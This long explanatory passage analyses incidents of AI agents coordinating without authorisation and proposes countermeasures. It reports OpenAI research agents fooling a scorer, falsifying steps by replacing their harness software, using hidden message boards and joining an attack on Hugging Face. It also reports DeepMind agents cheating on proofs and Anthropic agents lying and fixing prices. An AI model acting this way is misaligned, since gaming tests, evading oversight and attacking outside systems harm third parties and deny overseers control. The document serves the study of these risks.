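Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had read that the scorer also checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so they thought the flags alone would not be enough and spent days looking for ways to fool the check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could have passed by handing in the flags.

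In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the agents to people who improvise ways to communicate in a disaster. He argues that a group's coordination, the accuracy of its beliefs and its respect for limits are separate matters. These agents coordinated fairly well but did badly at forming accurate beliefs and respecting limits.

Some agents risked their own scores to help others learn more about the scorer. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scoring. Several agents left scripts that would report to the others after they stopped running. Leaving a script, which one agent called altruistic, could only help the others, and a faulty script could ruin the score of the agent that left it.

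The agents often sacrificed less than it appears, because recruiters sought out those that were nearly out of budget. They told at least one agent that it had nothing to lose, since it had already seen its flag and the supposed check would disqualify it. The agent that first proposed the scripts had more at stake. It prepared an ambitious script, then deleted it minutes before submitting. It estimated that the trick had less than a 5% chance of helping, while the risk to its own task might be over 20%.

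Joining the attack on Hugging Face was more serious. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. But Simon notes that some agents declined to take part or challenged the others.

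### What remains disputed

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August account also describes looking up solutions online as a main cause. METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits better with what the agents already knew, because they could produce every flag without Hugging Face's help, and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But a dataset of earlier test runs could have helped with both, and the 700 agents probably had more than one motive among them.

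People also disagree about how much the other agents mattered. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication resulted from training in which agents work together on one task. It found that serious cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. METR's investigation did not cover the model's training.

The agents ran without the usual safeguards. According to Anderson, OpenAI had intentionally disabled its monitoring systems for these tests. OpenAI says only that it did not use the same level of safeguards as in its public products. METR says that filters against hacking were switched off for GPT-5.6 Sol, and thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how the same models would behave with the safeguards on.

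The agents had been leaving each other messages since May. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about it. Their repairs wiped an earlier message board without them realising what they had deleted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

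METR's evidence is unusually detailed but has weaknesses. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might have made the group seem better coordinated than it was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report points out any removals that were important to its conclusions.

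### Coordination in other places

OpenAI's agents had also used a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming. Starting in May, agents doing timed research tasks made about 17,000 edits there under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Simon cautions that the agents chose these names themselves, so the number of agents is unknown.

Agents from more than one developer have coordinated without authorisation. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson, copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than what happened at OpenAI. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports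 that AISI found unauthorised actions by agents built on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Cheats and whistleblowers

Many agents in a Google DeepMind experiment objected when others cheated. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published the experiment in September 2026, and the details here come from press accounts. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. The agents had permission to talk to each other on a public bulletin board and by direct message, and a shared library automatically stored every proof that the grader accepted.

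The agents solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. Then one discovered that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the grader did not detect this. Other agents found its fake proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Nine agents cheated readily, and five more cheated after first refusing. Another 24 reported or resisted the cheating, about 63% of the 38 agents involved on either side, and 62 never noticed it. One agent that changed its mind had seen others cheat without consequences and decided that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff". Honest agents were also under pressure because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit a proof.

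The objectors inspected the fake proofs, warned others and refused to continue. Some sent complaints through a channel they believed went to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until afterwards. tbreak adds that agents could not remove fake proofs or punish the cheats. The objectors therefore had no effect on the outcome, even though they outnumbered the cheats.

### Did approved channels make the difference?

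Paglieri and colleagues think open communication helped the objectors. The library that spread the cheating also let honest agents see it. According to tbreak, the researchers contrast this with recent cases in which agents used hidden channels and few objected. The OpenAI incident fits that pattern, but it also differed from the library case in other ways.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
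| **Agents** | Tens of thousands, of which about 1,200 used the board | 100, all with access to the channels |
| **Channel** | Improvised and unauthorised | Provided by the researchers |
| **Who found it** | Mostly agents already looking for a way to cheat | Every agent had it from the start |
| **Effect of cheating on other agents** | Could help them pass | Took problems away from them |
| **Main model** | Internal research model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

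The way agents found the board could explain much of the difference. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" can mean, only 6% of them used the board, compared with the 14% that cheated at DeepMind. Agents that would have objected may never have seen the messages. There would also have been little dissent at DeepMind in a group made up only of the 14 agents that cheated.

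The agents' incentives also differed. At DeepMind, each fake proof took a problem away from honest agents, so those agents had a self-interested reason to complain. At OpenAI, a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent on the board, and the main victims were not on it.

Other experiments also count against the idea that it matters most whether the channel was approved. Anthropic's pricing agents began fixing prices almost as soon as they were given a private channel, while some of its warring agents negotiated a truce through ordinary project files. Whether agents outside a scheme can see it and have a reason to object seems more important. Testing this would require giving the same model the same tasks and randomly varying who can read the messages. Even if openness produces more objections, someone still has to act on them.

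### Anderson's reading of the incidents

Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation appeared on the same day as METR's report. He argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member seems safe. His clearest example is a hacking group that used Claude for espionage, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers split the operation into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate agents, so neither the model's refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped them.

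Anderson applies this more cautiously to the OpenAI agents. They shared discoveries and cited each other's behaviour as a reason to continue, but those that found the board were probably already misbehaving, so their peers may have given them more of an excuse than a motive. He calls his claims about this case somewhat speculative because many details, including how much safety training the models had received, were not public.

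Agents that work together do not always achieve more with the same amount of computing. In an Anthropic test, 45 Mythos Preview agents searching for software flaws together found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the group used about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the parts of the code that both searched, they did about equally well for the amount of text used. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where one discovery can lead to another. METR's findings partly support this, since the OpenAI agents ran experiments that no agent could have run alone, such as observing the scorer after an agent had shut down.

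Anderson also warns that many copies of a model could turn harmful together without sharing a hidden long-term goal, because something in their surroundings or a message from another agent might affect them all in the same way. He therefore recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family. METR observed that agents arriving during the attack joined it very quickly, which is consistent with this warning, though many of them were also stuck on impossible tasks.

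Anderson claims that rogue groups will tend to become more ambitious. One reason he gives, which he marks as speculative, is that ambitious goals spread best within a group. He also expects agents with ambitious goals to be more likely to form such groups, and he expects attempts to shut groups down to leave the most persistent ones. He says the OpenAI case gives mixed evidence. The agents' methods became more ambitious, growing from a request for help into an attack on another company, but their aim was still to pass a test.

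Training agents to avoid one of these problems can make another worse. OpenAI believes training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them too willing to defer to others. But when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to do business, the model began lying, threatening rivals and forming cartels in a simulated market. According to Anderson, this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

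### Did any agent change its own goals?

None of the published evidence shows an agent in these cases rewriting its own goals. The agents responded to what they saw and read. OpenAI says its agents adopted goals from one another, but it means they took on tasks and priorities from messages. No agent edited its weights or original instructions to make those goals last.

Some agents did modify themselves in other ways. The DeepMind agent that discovered the cheating method saved it in its memory for future runs, and others added it to their reference files. At least 96 of the OpenAI agents' transcripts contain steps the agents falsified, in some cases by replacing part of the software that ran their commands. The agents that replaced this software changed their own harness to deceive the scorer, but their goal stayed the same.

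The agents' behaviour may still have affected the goals of later models. During training in May and June, OpenAI's agents sometimes earned rewards by cheating, which reinforced the cheating. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what the research model did in July. The agents did not plan this effect, so it is closer to value drift than to a deliberate change of goals. The newsletter Import AI (2026) raises the concern that improvised communication could also make it easier for AI systems to develop harmful goals of their own.

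After OpenAI accidentally wiped the first message board, new agents built another within days, although they had no old messages to read. The tendency to look for other agents therefore seems to have come from the model and its situation. The group's customs, however, spread through the board. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. METR found that a later set of agents discovered the board and adopted the practice from the messages there.

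## Identity, reputation and rules against collusion

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would each wait for human approval when alone may all act without it when they are together. A group like the one at OpenAI may therefore be hard to stop even if each agent would defer to people on its own.

### Accepting correction alone but not together

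In their model, an agent can act, wait for a person to approve the action, or switch itself off. The person knows the action's true value u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves with probability e^(u/β)/(e^(u/β) + 1), where a higher β means more mistakes. The agent has only an estimate of u, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting lets the person block a bad action, but they may also block a good one. Waiting is the agent's best choice when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

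Suppose agents A and B each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their combined value is 0.4 times that of A's campaign plus 0.6 times that of B's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If B has switched itself off, A expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. B also waits if A is off. The table shows what each agent expects when neither is off, with A's expectation first.

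| | B launches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If B waits, A does slightly better by launching, and if B launches, A still prefers to launch. B does better by launching when A does, so both launch without asking, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent thinks will lose money.

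This does not happen when the value of taking both actions equals the sum of their separate values. In that case, a group of any size accepts correction if each member does. Even a small departure from this condition is enough to break the result. Suppose A expects 0.4 from its campaign, and running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. If B launches, launching is worth 0.55 to A, above the limit of 0.5, so A launches too.

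Agrawal and colleagues also give a simpler example outside their formal model. Two countries' AI systems detect a cyberattack. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and a system will act if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will act.

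The formal results cover two agents that choose at the same time, cannot communicate and share one overseer. They also depend on human error, because if the manager always picked the best option, waiting would never be worse than launching. An agent that ranked deference above all its other values would have no reason to launch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes such a design and also requires an agent's successors to respect shutdown commands. The guarantee covers the agent and its successors, but not unrelated agents it interacts with.

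Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss how they will behave as a group, but developers still mostly test them this way. In August 2026, Anderson found only two exceptions in the reports that developers publish with new models: a set of basic tests of group abilities for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated market in which agents run competing businesses.

### What a reputation needs

An agent's past behavior may show how it will treat others if inspecting the agent cannot. Reputation can keep agents honest only if each agent has a lasting identity, its conduct is recorded under that identity, and a bad record leaves it worse off.

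Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each round, and there is always an 80% chance of another round. Defecting on a cooperator gains it 1. If its record follows it, later partners defect too, and it loses 1 in every later round, for an average total of 4. If the record follows it only with probability s, the expected loss is 4s, so the agent does better by defecting when s is below a quarter. An agent that can always return under a new name has no reason to cooperate if its partners trust newcomers.

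Partners could instead defect on every new name for its first two rounds. An agent that cheated and changed its name would then lose 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is more than it gained. But honest newcomers would face the same two rounds of defection. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described this drawback of easily changed pseudonyms on the internet.

Software agents can be copied and modified as well as renamed. If a developer forks an agent with a good record into two, both can claim the record, and one can cheat while the other keeps trading. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a developer that replaces a punished "Model A" with "Model A.1", which differs by 1% and starts with a clean record. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change to count as a new one.

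Self-modification also makes a record of fair dealing less useful, because an agent may have since rewritten the instructions that made it fair. An agent that is about to stop running has no reason to fear a bad record, which is why recruiters in the OpenAI group looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets.

### Repairing identity

An identifier can tie an agent to a cryptographic key. The agent signs its messages with the key, and others check the signature against a public register that names its principal. This stops strangers from impersonating it, but two copies that hold the same key look like one agent. A register could handle copies by giving each one a new identifier that links to the parent and inherits the parent's record, including the bad parts.

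A signed history of versions would show when an agent had changed. Each entry would contain a fingerprint of the agent's code, instructions and weights, and a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that nobody could remove an entry unnoticed. If agent B inspected version 12 of agent A on Monday and met version 15 on Friday, B would know that its inspection was out of date, but not whether version 15 was trustworthy. Proofs about successors try to solve that problem. An agent that updates its memory after every task would also fill its history with records of harmless changes.

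The history is useful only if A is running the version it lists. Remote attestation can show this. A protected part of the computer measures the software as it loads and signs the result, and B compares that result with the listed fingerprint. Anything the agent loads later needs a new measurement. B still can't tell what a neural network will do from the fingerprint of its weights.

Holding the principal liable avoids much of this difficulty. A company that must pay for the harm its agents do has a reason to keep track of them, and it stays the same company no matter how often its agents fork. Liability fails when nobody can identify the principal or the principal can't pay. It is also hard to apportion when agents from many companies have contributed to the harm.

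Parts of this system already exist. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google published in April 2025, each agent presents a card that describes it and names its provider. Since July 2025, the provider can sign the card. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released the same month, signs its requests to websites using an internet standard from 2024. Since 2024, Apple's devices have sent certain AI requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log.

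These systems identify a provider or a piece of software. None requires an agent to report how it has modified itself, and the provider chooses the version number on an Agent2Agent card. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still asking for comments on how existing identity standards should apply to agents.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including defects from later updates or learning under the manufacturer's control. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a firm whose agent had been cheated in a deal. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on liability for AI.

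### Whom agents believe

Even a perfect record would help only agents that can judge whom to trust. Anthropic tested this in two experiments. In the first, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, that depended on conditions it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of the situation, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar by noticing whose reports contradicted the others.

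As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. The same scout was the liar throughout an episode, so every contradiction counted against it. A liar that could change its identity between reports would be harder to catch.

The second experiment tested whether agents would believe a lone agent that was right. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts, unknown to the others, that favoured the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups based on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

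Making agents more suspicious would help with the lying scout but could make them more likely to dismiss a colleague who knows something important. Anthropic points out that human institutions handle this by making trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount witnesses who have something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Agents, by contrast, enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

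### Four ways to sustain cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with three other arrangements that should let selfish agents cooperate. They told six language models to maximise their own points in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here.

- **Repetition**: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see the last three rounds.
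- **Reputation**: players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent history. In a second version, they also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation**: players may let a mediator choose for them, and they know its rule in advance.
- **Contracts**: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A mediator can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it, and defecting for a player that delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player defects, either choice earns 1. A contract can also solve it by making a player who defects on a cooperator pay the cooperator 1.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, it earns 2, while defecting earns 1.5 instead of 3. Against a defector, it earns 1.5 instead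 of 0, while defecting earns 1.

In the next table, 0% means the players earned what they would have if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned what they would have if everyone had cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulated selection process in which models that earned more became more common. The researchers could not apply this process to reputation.

| | All six models equally common | After selection |
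|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners** | 23% | – |
| **Reputation, partner only** | 32% | – |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did worst even though every player had a fixed identity and an accurate record. Extra information about a partner's past made the models less cooperative. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. People seem to respond differently. In the most similar human experiment that Tewolde and colleagues know of, participants gave more under indirect reciprocity than when they dealt with the same partner again. Better identifiers alone may therefore do little to increase cooperation among agents like these.

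Contracts and mediators did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. Each player proposed a contract or a mediator, and the players then voted. In most games, all the players approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better than mediators until selection removed such models.

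Each combination of models played each game only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single pairing. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and none could modify itself. If an agent can modify itself, a rewrite between rounds can undo the threat of punishment that sustains cooperation in repeated games. A mediator, by contrast, makes the move itself, so a player that has delegated to it has no later chance to defect. A contract still holds after a rewrite if an outside party can take the payment from the agent's principal.

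All four mechanisms also allow an equilibrium in which every agent defects, and none of them protects anyone outside the game. For example, two sellers could write a contract that fines whichever of them cuts its price. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could help agents collude.

### Measures borrowed from human cartels

Idowu and colleagues examine how the methods people have long used against cartels might carry over to AI agents. The simplest method is punishment. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. A platform could punish an agent by lowering its rewards, taking away its tools or memory, or excluding it from the market. In a simulation by Chica and co-authors, pricing algorithms colluded less as the penalty for high prices rose, and hardly at all when the penalty was large. That penalty was part of the algorithms'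 learning rule, so an agent that could edit its own learning rule might remove it. Exclusion fails if the agent can return under a new identity. Investigators may also be unable to tell which agent, or which part of its training, caused the collusion.

Cartels also break up when members can gain by confessing. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to. In 2023, Banerjee proposed a version for pricing algorithms. An authority promises that if the other sellers retaliate against the first one to cut its price, it will make up that seller's lost revenue. In the earlier Bertrand example, the authority would cover the loss of about 11 per period, and the firm would keep its one-time gain of about 7. Each seller then has a reason to cut first, and if they all cut at once, the authority pays nothing.

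Agents could abuse such a scheme by taking turns to collude and confess. They might also file false reports against competitors, and a neural network's account of a conspiracy is harder to check than a set of emails. An agent that drifted into charging high prices without any plan may have nothing to confess. Whistleblowing also works only if someone reads the reports, and the complaints in the Google DeepMind experiment went unread.

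Monitoring looks easier with agents than with people, because a platform can record every message, price and change to memory. It could search these records for suspicious patterns and audit some agents at random, so that they can't tell when they will be checked. But it is hard to know what honest behaviour would look like. Agents built on the same model may choose the same price without coordinating, and new markets have no reliable record of competitive behaviour for comparison. A detector may also miss collusion once the agents have modified themselves. Anderson adds that training agents against a monitor can teach them to hide bad behaviour if it still earns high rewards.

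Market designers try to make collusion hard from the start. Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others before they can respond. Container shipping companies had announced price rises in ways that could signal their plans to each other. The European Commission had them stop publishing such intentions but did not fine them. A platform for AI agents could delay information about rivals, show only averages, bring in new competitors, or give every agent a temporary name. But agents may find channels that the designers overlooked, as OpenAI's agents did with folder names.

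Temporary names also conflict with reputation, which depends on lasting ones. A platform could reconcile the two by keeping each agent's real identity private and showing other agents only a temporary name and a reputation score. Agents could then avoid bad partners without being able to recognise old accomplices. But they would have to trust the platform's scores, and an unusual score could reveal an agent's identity.

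Idowu and colleagues group the remaining measures under governance: documenting how an agent works, keeping its developers away from the controls used to police it, rotating agents and overseers, releasing systems in stages, and keeping a switch that lets people stop everything. Documents and staged tests describe only the version that somebody examined, and a self-modifying agent may have changed since then. Some public buyers make bidders certify that they have not consulted competitors, but a company could sign in good faith without knowing what its agent had arranged. If agents in a group have reasons to act before anyone can use the off switch, it is least reliable when it is most needed.

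### What competition law covers

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant under the firm's control, so a firm can't escape liability because software chose its prices. Holding the firm responsible avoids the question of whether an agent is still the same agent after a rewrite, but it leaves open when matching prices are illegal.

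In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Competitors that only watch and match each other's prices do not break it, so tacit adjustment between independent agents is generally lawful, even if prices end up as high as a cartel's.

Recent rules mostly concern competitors that share software or data. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, forbids firms from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. The term covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Since December 2025, New York has restricted landlords' use of software that pools data from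 several owners to recommend rents.

In November 2025, the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and could train its models on that data only once it was at least 12 months old. This would limit what each landlord's recommendation can reveal about other landlords, much like the delayed information that Idowu and colleagues suggest for agents.

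These rules apply more clearly to a shared pricing service than to the agents in the experiments. In California, two shops might count as using a common pricing algorithm if their separate agents run on the same language model and read each other's public prices, but a court would also have to find a conspiracy or coercion. The case would be much stronger if the agents had agreed on minimum prices in a private chat than if they had only matched each other's prices, as Anthropic's agents did after losing their private channel, though the harm to customers could be similar.

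### Preventing collusion without preventing cooperation

Most of these measures limit what agents know about each other or make them less alike, and both approaches also hinder honest cooperation. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, agents that knew too little about each other defected even when cooperation would have been welcome. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that restricting communication also hinders agents that share a legitimate task.

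Mixing model families has a similar drawback. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and co-authors in which a market with more agents and more varied algorithms had less collusion. But agents with different habits can also fail to coordinate when they should, like the two models that had learned different countries' driving rules.

Separating agents does little harm when they have no good reason to cooperate. An agent that checks another's work needs to see the work, but it doesn't need to know which model produced it or exchange private messages with that model. The checker can also come from a different model family, as Anderson recommends for monitors. The same separation would remove much of the benefit of working together for a team of agents that must divide up a task.

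Another option is to restrict how agents recognise each other. The tournaments of Glass banned secret handshakes, in which a strategy favours others that contain a certain phrase, but let strategies respond to how others behave. This rule would stop a clique that excludes honest newcomers for no good reason, but not a cartel whose members keep their prices high as long as others do, because they are responding to behaviour.

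Regulators could instead require agents to cooperate through channels that outsiders can inspect. Contracts and public mediators suit this approach because their terms are set before anyone acts, and a regulator can reject terms that harm customers. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts and mediators also produced more cooperation among a mixture of models than repeated interaction did, so honest agents might lose little by relying on them. But repeated interaction worked almost as well after selection, and it requires no document, message or third party, so agents that meet often enough could keep prices high without using the approved channel.
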